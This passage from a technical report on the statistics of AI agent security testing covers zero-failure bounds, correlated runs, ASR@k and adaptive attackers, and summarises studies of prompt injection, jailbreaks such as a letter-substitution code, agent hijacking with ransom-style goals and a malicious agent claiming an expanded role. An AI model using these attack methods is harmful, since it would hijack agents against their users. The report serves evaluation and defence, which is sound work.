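To measure how often such intervals are wrong, Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and known success rates, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The normal intervals contained it too rarely at all four sizes. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to the intended 95%. The exact interval contained the true rate often enough but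 was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Miller's advice also assumed large benchmarks. In his worked example, an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time.

Bootstrapping, another common method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the observed results. For model D, every sample consists of 30 zeros, so the bootstrap interval also has no width. In Arawjo's simulations with samples of 15 to 100 items, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and he advises against them for fewer than 100 items. He also found that when two models answer the same yes-or-no items, an interval by Bonett and Price has better coverage in the worst cases and gives fewer false alarms than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. His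 software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### What a pooled rate describes

Pooling means treating the runs from several cells as one sample. When all its cells are pooled, the invented matrix has 4 harmful runs in 120, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 7.5%, compared with 45% for a single clean cell. The team can justify pooling if it has good reason to think the cells share one failure rate, or if it wants to know the average over a particular mix of cells, whether or not their rates differ.

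In the second case, the pooled rate is useful only to the extent that the mix of models and variants is realistic. The 3.3% is the success rate when the four models are equally common and each attacker picks one of the six variants at random. A company that uses only model A learns little from it. It also understates the success rate of an attacker who has discovered that variant 3 works and uses nothing else, which is 15% over the four models.

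Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also distinguish two meanings of a model's average score. According to *New Report*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST, the score can refer to the questions in the benchmark or to the larger population of similar questions. The second claim is more uncertain because it depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. Similarly, a security test's results can refer to these six variants or to all attacks of the same general kind.

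An average also hides how failures are distributed. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. On two sets of reasoning tasks, a group of models scored about 83% on average. On one set, some questions were much harder than others, but the models' answers to each question were fairly consistent. On the other set, difficulty varied less between questions, while answers to the same question varied more. Similarly, an agent that fails 40% of the time against one attack variant and never against the other five has the same average failure rate as an agent that fails 6.7% of the time against all six. An attacker who can find the best variant would succeed 40% of the time against the first agent and 6.7% of the time against the second.

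### Between pooling and separate estimates

Complete pooling assumes that all models have the same failure rate, so it cannot show a difference between them. Estimating each model separately assumes that one model's results provide no information about another's failure rate, even if the models are similar and face the same attacks. A hierarchical model lies between these extremes, assuming that the models' failure rates differ but come from a common distribution. It uses all the results to estimate the centre and spread of that distribution.

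In this example, the common distribution is Beta(2, 58), which averages 3.3% and carries as much weight as 60 earlier runs, two of them harmful. Model A had 3 harmful runs in 30, so its estimate is (3 + 2)/(30 + 60), or 5.6%.

| Method | Model A (3/30) | Model B (1/30) | Model C (0/30) | Model D (0/30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 10% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical estimate (invented distribution) | 5.6% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
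| Complete pooling | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The hierarchical estimates pull the extremes toward the average, which offsets part of the error from picking the best and worst models. The probability that A is worse than D is 89%, down from 94% with separate uniform priors. The example fixes the common distribution, but a full analysis would also treat that distribution's weight of 60 runs as uncertain. Four models with four harmful runs between them provide very little information about how much models differ, so the result would depend heavily on the team's prior assumptions.

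Hierarchical models are more useful when there are many cells or earlier tests to learn from. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) finds them more stable than either extreme, especially when some items have many more runs than others. AISI has released HiBayES, a framework for fitting them to evaluation results. NIST cautions that hierarchical models require more assumptions than simple averages, although they also offer ways to check some of those assumptions.

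A team can choose how much to pool by comparing how well different models predict observations left out of the fitting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices using a language model with novices using only the internet, had success-or-failure data from five tasks. The researchers used this method to compare models that treated the tasks separately with models that partly pooled them, and chose a partly pooled one. With only four harmful runs, such a comparison would rarely give a clear answer.

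### Runs that share a variant

The 9.5% bound for 30 clean runs holds even if the six variants differ in strength, because unequal rates make a clean record less likely than equal rates with the same average. The bound is too low if the team wants to generalise to other variants of the same kind, because the team has sampled only six variants and learns less from five runs with one variant than from single runs with five different ones.

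Statisticians measure this loss with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs that share a variant. At ρ = 0, the variant makes no difference. At ρ = 1, each variant either always works or never does, and repeating it adds nothing. With *m* runs per variant, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

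With five runs per variant and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 30 runs provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26%. This bound is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the spread of an average rather than the probability of seeing no failures.

A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It assumes that each variant has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with average θ. When ρ is 0.5, this distribution is Beta(θ, 1 − θ). Writing *b* for 1 − θ, the probability that five runs of one variant are all clean is

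*b*(*b* + 1)(*b* + 2)(*b* + 3)(*b* + 4)/120

If θ is 20%, *b* is 0.8 and the probability of five clean runs is 0.61. If the runs were independent, it would be 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The probability is higher here because most variants drawn from this distribution succeed either rarely or very often, and those that rarely succeed usually produce five clean runs. All six variants are clean with probability 0.61⁶, or about 5.3%. This falls to 5% when θ is 20.4%, so the upper bound is about 20%, more than twice the original 9.5%.

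| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Bound from those runs | Beta-binomial bound on 0/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.16 | 26 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 26% | 20% |
| 0.74 | 3.96 | 7.6 | 33% | 28% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 39% | 39% |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured two of these correlations in real evaluations, finding ρ of about 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Both values are for correct answers rather than successful attacks, so they only show how widely ρ can vary. Small rewordings of one attack may resemble problems from one template, while attacks that share only a goal may have much less in common.

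Qiu also showed that confidence intervals are too narrow when evaluators ignore the correlation. In repeated draws of 100 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time. Miller had already warned about this and recommended standard errors that account for groups of related questions. On one reading benchmark, those standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

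But corrections based only on the results at hand need enough groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's correction also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data, while a Bayesian model of the same beta-binomial type worked at every sample size they tried. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the programming tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one.

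A row of zeros contains no information about ρ. Model A's row gives an estimate of about 0.12, but three harmful runs are far too few to rely on. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results or a pilot test. When the problems came from few sources, this restored the coverage of the intervals for single-attempt scores to 93–98%. He warns that ρ is specific to each combination of model and benchmark, so a value from one model may not suit another. A team without suitable earlier data can report the bound for several values of ρ.

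The same correlation weakens the comparison between A and D, because Fisher's test also treats all runs as independent. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which studies whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, reports this problem in one of its checks. That check treated 98 sets of answers to only seven items as independent, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

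A safer method compares the models variant by variant. This also removes the effect of differences in strength between the variants, since both models face the same six. Model A did worse than D on variants 3 and 5, and they tied on the other four. A sign test ignores the ties, and two differences would point the same way by chance half the time, so *p* is 0.5. Even if A had done worse on all six variants, *p* would only fall to 0.03, whether the team had run each variant five times or five hundred.

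## What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

The rates so far describe a single attempt. An attacker who hides the same instruction in fifty emails, or sends one email to fifty people using the same agent, may need only one attempt to succeed. The relevant measure in both cases is ASR@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

### From one attempt to many

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts do not affect one another, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is the remainder:

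ASR@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

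When the per-attempt success rate *p* is low and attempts are few, ASR@k is close to *k* times *p*. As attempts increase, it rises more slowly, because a later attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed. The chance that an attack fails in all five runs of a cell is 1 − ASR@5, so an attack with a 2% success rate would have no successes in about 90% of such cells.

The upper bound for a test without failures carries over to repeated attempts. Putting the exact bound on *p* after *n* clean runs into the formula gives a 95% upper bound on ASR@k of

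1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*)

which depends only on the ratio of attempts to clean runs. Model D in the invented matrix had 25 valid runs without harm. That result is compatible with an ASR@5 of 45% and an ASR@25 of 95%. To bring the bound on ASR@10 down to 5%, the team would need 585 clean runs.

### Estimating ASR@k from recorded runs

When a cell contains some harmful runs, the team could use the observed rate as *p* in the formula. Variant 3 harmed model A in two of five runs, which gives an ASR@2 of 1 − 0.6², or 64%. On average, this method underestimates the success rate over two or more attempts. The formula's curve flattens as *p* rises, so overestimating *p* raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

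The usual estimator avoids this by counting combinations. With *c* successes in *n* runs, there are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* of the runs, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those picks contain no success. The estimate is the share of picks with at least one success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Three of the five runs of variant 3 on model A were harmless. Five runs make ten pairs, and three of those pairs contain only harmless runs, so the estimate of ASR@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. For three attempts the estimate is 90%, and for four or five it is 100% because any four of the runs include a harmful one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this estimator in *Depth, Not Breadth*, together with the average number of attempts needed for a first success, (*n* + 1)/(*c* + 1), which is two here. They stress that the estimator is exact for the recorded runs, however those runs came about. It describes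 an attacker's chances only if the runs were genuinely different attempts.

A clean cell has *c* = 0, so every pick is free of successes and the estimate is zero for each *k* up to 5. Six attempts have no estimate, because six runs can't be picked from five. Putting a rate of zero into the first formula gives zero for 50 or 1,000 attempts, but this assumes that the true rate is zero. The upper bound on ASR@5 after five clean runs is 95%, so those runs are compatible with almost any true ASR@5.

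### Why the average rate is not enough

Two agents can have the same average success rate and very different values of ASR@k. In the following invented example, ASR@50 is the chance that at least one of 50 attempts in a scenario succeeds, averaged over scenarios.

| Invented agent | Average rate per attempt | ASR@50 | Five-run cells that stay clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every scenario | 10% | 99.5% | 59% |
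| 50% in one scenario in five, 0% in the rest | 10% | 20% | 81% |

With repeated attempts, an attacker can break the first agent in nearly every scenario. Against the second agent, repetition helps only in the one vulnerable scenario, where at least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. An attacker who can choose the scenario would still do better against the second agent.

For a given average success rate, the average ASR@k is generally lower when the rate varies between scenarios. Applying the formula to the average rate therefore gives an upper bound, and the true value may be far below it.

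In the invented matrix, the average success rate is 4 in 120. If all 24 cells shared that rate, ASR@50 would be 82%. If only the three cells with harmful runs were vulnerable, at rates of 40%, 20% and 20%, ASR@50 would be about 12.5%. The matrix fits both possibilities, so the team should estimate ASR@k in each cell and then average the estimates. For five attempts, the average is 3 cells in 24, or 12.5%, but the team has no estimate for 50 attempts.

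### Experiments with repeated attempts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), describes an early experiment with repeated attacks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The attacker had five goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files away, delete them and demand a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

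If every attack had worked 57% of the time in every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The remaining 20%, where all 25 failed, suggests that some attacks rarely or never worked in some tasks. Success rates and damage both differed widely between the five goals. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious script and less often to steal files on a large scale, both of which are serious.

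In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how ASR@k changes on newer models as k increases from one. In their simulation, a supervisor agent assigns tasks to nine specialised agents, one of which is malicious and tries to join tasks outside its area. In the simplest attack, it only claims that its role has expanded. The researchers ran this attack 12 times per model, starting from the same state each time, and averaged ASR@k over the tasks that the malicious agent should not have joined.

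For Qwen3.8-Flash and Gemini-3.6-Flash, the attack's success rate rose from below 20% with one attempt to around 65% with repeated attempts. For Kimi-K3, it rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Most of the increase came within the first few attempts. In the study's main results, this attack had a single-attempt success rate of 16% against both Flash models. If that rate had applied to every task, 12 attempts would have raised it to 88% rather than around 65%, so here too some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

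*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran each test case three times, so its results allow a direct check for such differences. It tested 11 models in the OpenClaw harness, using 726 cases with attacks designed for agents. Averaged over the models, 47.4% of cases led to harm in at least one run (RTR@1) and 21.8% in all three (RTR@3). RTR@k is easy to confuse with ASR@k, but it counts cases with harm in at least *k* of the three runs, so it falls as *k* grows, and RTR@1 corresponds to ASR@3.

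The table below compares the results for three of the models with the results expected if every case had the same success rate. The average per run and the expected values are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Average per run | Harm in at least one of three runs | Expected with equal rates | Harm in all three runs | Expected with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 15.2% | 21% | 2.1% | 0.04% |
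| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.0% | 19.7% | 36% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.4% | 77.7% | 94% | 43.7% | 23% |

All three models failed in fewer cases than they would have if every attack were equally likely to succeed, but they failed more consistently in those cases. Repetition mattered most for GPT-5.4. Allowing three attempts doubled the attack success rate against it, but raised the rate against Sonnet 4.5 by only 40%, because many attacks on Sonnet either worked every time or never did. These rates don't apply to prompt injection, because in about half of the benchmark's attack cases the malicious request comes from the user in a single message.

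Chat models without tools show a similar mixture. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the labels varied across seeds for 5% of requests at temperature 0 and 24% at temperature 1.0. Some of this variation came from errors by the labelling model.

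One answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, and Larsen recommends ten answers per request when a test mixes temperatures. Ten answers are enough to establish what the model usually does, but they can miss the occasional answer that helps an attacker. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the majority label is "refusal", and all ten answers will be refusals in 60% of tests.

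In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues tested two defences by sending each of 100 harmful requests 100 times to Gemma-2-9B, an open chat model. One defence, SAGE, has the model assess each request before answering it, and it stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%, so it let through about 22 times as many. But the classifier's roughly 440 failures were concentrated in 10 requests, while SAGE's 20 or so were spread over 12. With 100 attempts per request, slightly more requests therefore succeeded at least once against SAGE, despite its lower failure rate per attempt.

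### Repetitions that are not independent attempts

An early version of that experiment had a fault that is easy to introduce by accident. One of its attacks rewrites each harmful request as a programming exercise in the same way every time, so all 100 prompts for a request were identical. The target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so its answers varied only because of how the server grouped requests for processing. Zhang and colleagues had 100 real responses per request, and nothing looked wrong when they read them, but they had in effect recorded one attempt 100 times. They raised the temperature to 1.0 and repeated the whole experiment.

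They now recommend checking for faults by counting the distinct responses to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and taking the median over requests. This median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a fault, because a filter that blocks a request may always return the same refusal.

A team testing agents can compare traces in the same way. On the deterministic server that Bounite and Iklassov used, five runs with a fixed seed would have counted as one attempt. The test should vary whatever varies in real use. If the deployed agent also gives every attacker the same response to the same input, recording one attempt is realistic, and repeating the attack unchanged gains the attacker nothing.

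Part of the variation may come from the defence. SAGE uses the model's own sampled text to decide whether a request is acceptable, so every new attempt gets a new decision. When Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness, attacks on SAGE lost much more of their success than attacks on an undefended model, on all four models they tried. The difference was much smaller for a defence that uses a separate model with fixed settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest screening requests in a separate, deterministic step, although they did not measure how many harmless requests it would block.

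Attempts can also build on one another, in which case the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the agents kept their memory between attacks. Gemini-3.6-Flash reached a success rate of 100% after three attacks, and Kimi-K3 went from about 20% after one to nearly 90% after nine. In one long trace with Qwen3.8-Flash, the ninth and last attack came at task 63 of 100, but the malicious agent's participation peaked at about 67% near task 80 because its claims were still in memory. Five runs that each start from a clean copy cannot show this effect, so a team testing agents with persistent memory would have to run a sequence of attacks on one continuing agent.

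### Scorers that make mistakes

ASR@k counts a scenario as broken if any of the k attempts is scored as a success, even if that score is wrong. If a scorer wrongly reports harm in 1% of harmless runs, an agent that never does harm will appear to fail 1% of the time when each scenario is attempted once, but 63% of the time when each is attempted 100 times.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, without any attack wording, to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. The model failed on all 50 requests under a scorer that looks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a failure. It failed on 80% under a classifier trained on human preferences, and on 50% under a stricter scorer that uses a language model to judge whether the answer is specific and convincing. Some of the answers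 without a refusal were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

With a single answer per request, all three scorers had scored this model at 0%. Collecting repeated answers therefore uncovered real failures as well as scoring errors. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated the true share at about 42%, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as an informal estimate based on that reader's own judgment.

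The definition of harm can have a similar effect even if the scorer applies it correctly. In one set of experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth*, 100 attempts broke SAGE for 67, 22 and 15 of the 100 requests on three models. Counting only answers with practically useful details reduced those numbers to 24, 8 and 1. A team that reports ASR@k should therefore check the successful runs by hand, starting with scenarios that have only one. Successful runs are far fewer than clean runs, and each can decide whether a whole scenario counts as broken.

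### Success per attempt and per scenario

The number of attempts can also change which of two attacks looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps requests in fiction with one that keeps rewriting them. On the model Vicuna, the fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer per request, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five answers per request, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. This limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

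A report on a new model therefore needs to state how many attempts each figure covers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model built for coding and agent tasks, contains several kinds of figures that readers could easily confuse.

| Test of Beam | Attempts | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed injection in simulated office and similar tasks | 949 attacked runs | Share of runs that reached the attacker's goal | 3.1% |
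| Simulated malicious user in agent tasks | 10 runs per scenario | Average share of harmful runs | 14.5% |
| Automated attacker, including prompt injection | Up to 200 per scenario | Share of attempts that succeeded, and share of scenarios with any success | Low per attempt, but most prompt injection scenarios broken |

The last test came from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Its automated attacker rarely succeeded on any given attempt. It found a successful attack in fewer than half of the biological and chemical weapons scenarios, but in most scenarios in the other areas, including prompt injection. Reflection explains that the rate per attempt measures how often an attack works, while the rate per scenario measures whether a determined attacker can find one that works.

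If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only 0.35% per attempt would be enough to break half of the scenarios within 200 attempts. Gray Swan's attacker changes its method as it searches, so this calculation doesn't describe it exactly.

The success rate per attempt can also mislead if the attacker stops working on a scenario after the first success. Suppose an attacker breaks five of ten scenarios on the first try and fails 200 times in each of the other five. That is five successes in 1,005 attempts, a rate of 0.5%, although the attacker broke half of the scenarios immediately. If the test allowed more attempts in the other five and those also failed, the rate would drop further and the model would look safer.

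The 14.5% rate in the second test is consistent with very different results over repeated attempts. If every scenario had that same rate, ten runs would produce harm at least once in 79% of scenarios. If harm were certain in some scenarios and impossible in the rest, the share of scenarios with any harm would still be 14.5% after ten runs. Publishing the number of harmful runs in each scenario would let readers calculate ASR@k for any number of attempts up to ten.

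Adding a short instruction to ignore commands found in tool outputs lowered the attack success rate against Beam from 3.1% to 0.3% in the first test, and from 3.6% to zero in 560 runs of a related one. If the success rate is the same in every task, 560 runs without a successful attack are compatible with a rate of up to 0.53% per attempt, or 23% over 50 attempts. Reflection also reports zeros like those in the invented matrix. In a separate test, documentation contained a hidden instruction to leak data, and Beam did not follow it in any of five runs. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per attempt.

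### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Companies deploy agents on a scale that no test can match, so it would be useful to predict rare failures from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour, even if it is one in a million, which gives more information than a count of harmful answers. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

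Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous query leads to harm with a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth most dangerous with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The tenth most dangerous of 1,000 queries is about as dangerous as the worst we would expect among 100, so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would then lead to harm about one time in 60.

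The actual method converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). On this scale, results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From the forecast probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of all *n* queries, they can also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer:

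1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the formula for ASR@k with a separate probability for each attempt, so it allows for differences between queries. In the experiments, the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause harm.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk from any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the paper's method. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, because it separates a risk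 of 1% from one of 10%. But the forecasts can warn of failures that did not occur in the test.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. Measuring whether answers are harmful in general requires repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, drawing at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether more than half of the answers to the worst query would be harmful. They also forecast how often a model would choose a harmful action in multiple-choice questions, which are closer to an agent's decisions but don't involve tools.

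The method uses only ten values, so a few unusual queries in the sample can shift the forecast considerably. It also assumes that queries in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The largest deployment the researchers could check had about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions.

The invented matrix is far too small for this method, which needs ten values when the matrix has only six variants. A variant with no harmful runs also has no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The team would need many more variants from the same source and enough runs of each to measure low rates above zero. Running 100 variants 100 times each would take 10,000 runs per model, and a variant that succeeds less than 1% of the time would still often show no harm. It would take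 less computation to stop the agent just after it has read the injection and sample only its next step many times. This could show how often the agent starts to follow the attack, but not how often it carries the attack out.

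## What other attack variants and adaptive attackers would find

More runs of the six invented variants would show more precisely how often those six succeed, but not how often a seventh would, because none of the runs used it.

### Why the seventh variant stays unmeasured

Suppose all six variants are blunt commands. Model C might ignore every injected instruction, or it might ignore blunt commands but follow, 60% of the time, an instruction that looks like a routine step of the user's task. All six attacks would fail in either case, so the team couldn't tell from the results which is true.

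| Result (invented) | Probability if C ignores all injections | Probability if C ignores only blunt ones | Shift toward the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 clean runs of the six blunt variants | 100% | 100% | None |
| 30,000 clean runs of the six blunt variants | 100% | 100% | None |
| 5 clean runs of a seventh, disguised variant | 100% | 1% | About 98 |

Five runs of the new variant are worth more here than 30,000 of the old ones.

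Zero successes on the tested attacks limits the success rate of other attacks only if some assumption connects them. The team might assume that its variants are a random sample from a larger family, such as all the texts that one attack generator writes. Then 59 randomly drawn variants, each run once without harm, would put an upper bound of 5% on the average success rate across the family, which would still allow one variant in twenty to work every time.

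The team might instead assume that real attackers use the same variants in different proportions. If no variant is more than *c* times as common in real use as in the test, the average rate in real use is at most *c* times the average rate in the test. Model C's bound was 9.5%, with each variant making up a sixth of the runs. If one variant made up half of all real attacks, *c* would be 3 and the bound would be about 29%. If real attackers also used a variant missing from the test, no finite *c* would exist, and this method would give no bound.

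### One attack in 36 configurations

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much success can vary within one family of attacks. The attacks involve no tools and try to make chat models answer harmful requests. The prompt uses examples to teach the model a letter-substitution code, then makes the request in that code. The attacker chooses how many of the 26 letters the code leaves unchanged and how many examples to include. The researchers used six values for each choice, which gave 36 configurations, and tried every configuration once on each of 100 requests against three small open models.

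| Model | Best configuration | Average of all 36 | Configurations with no success | Requests that at least one configuration broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 15 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 24 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 24 | 43% |

A tester who picked one configuration at random would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing 0 successes in 100 attempts against Llama. With six random configurations, the chance that all of them failed would have been only about 7%. But the variety of the configurations matters as much as their number. Every configuration that left 13 or fewer letters unchanged failed completely on Llama, so six variants that differed only in the number of teaching examples could all have failed, even though other attacks in the family worked.

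The best configuration on each model left all 26 letters unchanged, so there was no code to decipher. Many of the zeros may therefore have occurred because these small models couldn't use the code. A more capable model might understand the same prompts and comply.

Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate of every configuration tried, along with the share of requests on which at least one succeeded. The attacker gets 36 attempts per request under that second measure, so part of the increase over the best single configuration may come from repetition. Their second experiment, in which another language model wrote the attack prompt from one of three templates, has the same ambiguity. With one round each, the templates succeeded on 17% to 24% of requests on Mistral-7B, and at least one succeeded on 48%. Three independent attempts at those rates would succeed on 49%, so three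 tries of one template might have done nearly as well.

### Changes of wording

Changes much smaller than a new code can also turn a zero rate into a high one. In one test, an agent at a simulated trading firm is under financial pressure and receives an illegal insider tip. Researchers rewrote this scenario in 36 ways that kept the dilemma but changed the names, punctuation, phrasing or whole text. They ran each version 300 times on seven models.

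Three of the models traded on the tip in 0% of runs with some versions and in 70% to 88% with others. A result of 0 in 300 puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate, but only for that exact text. Changing only the company's name raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 43% to 88%. The GPT and Claude models refused under every version, so wording doesn't always matter. The scenario has no attacker, and prompt injections may be more or less sensitive to wording than this dilemma. In *GitInject*, for example, all the paraphrases of an attack failed in one location and all succeeded in another.

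### Attacks written for the tested system

An adaptive attacker watches how a particular system responds and revises the attack to suit. CAISI tried this in AgentDojo, again on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version withstood known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks specifically for it. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the simulated office environment and measured success on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

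Setting some tasks aside during development made the 81% more credible, because a team that keeps revising an attack on the same few tasks may end up with a text that works only on those. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments, which the red teamers had not used for development, so real attackers may not need to know the exact setting. The result shows that the 11% understated what skilled attackers could achieve, but CAISI doesn't state how many attempts the work took, so it's unclear how much effort they needed.

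*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar process for seven models acting as browser agents. It used 1,024 tasks, each with a web page that contains an injection. Most of the injections in its collection come from real websites. If the original injection fails, one language model diagnoses the failure from the record of the run, and another revises the injection's wording, format or position. The search continues until the attack succeeds or has used 64 attempts. In the following table, "Adapted" means success within 64 attempts, including the first.

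| Model | Original injection | Adapted | Adapted, goal changes only the agent's answer | Adapted, goal changes files, messages or other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
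| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

With the original injections, Kimi K2 failed on 6 tasks and Sonnet 5 on 21. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.006 for that difference, which is sound evidence that Kimi K2 was safer, but only against those injections. Against adapted attacks, Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven models and Sonnet 5 the least. A careful team that had tested only the original injections would have concluded that Kimi K2 was safer.

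Some of the increase could come from having 64 attempts instead of one. If Kimi K2 had the same 0.6% failure rate on every task, 64 independent repetitions would produce at least one failure on about 31% of tasks, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the observed 95%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the observed 31%, so the increase for that model does not by itself show that revising the attacks helped.

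*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by giving two attackers the same number of attempts. It used 50 cases from the computer-use benchmark by Liao and colleagues and counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished its user's task. Both attackers wrote injections for each case from a prepared list of techniques, but only one could also analyse failed runs and add new techniques to its list.

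| Model | Benchmark's fixed injection | Prepared techniques, up to 10 attempts | Learning from failures, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
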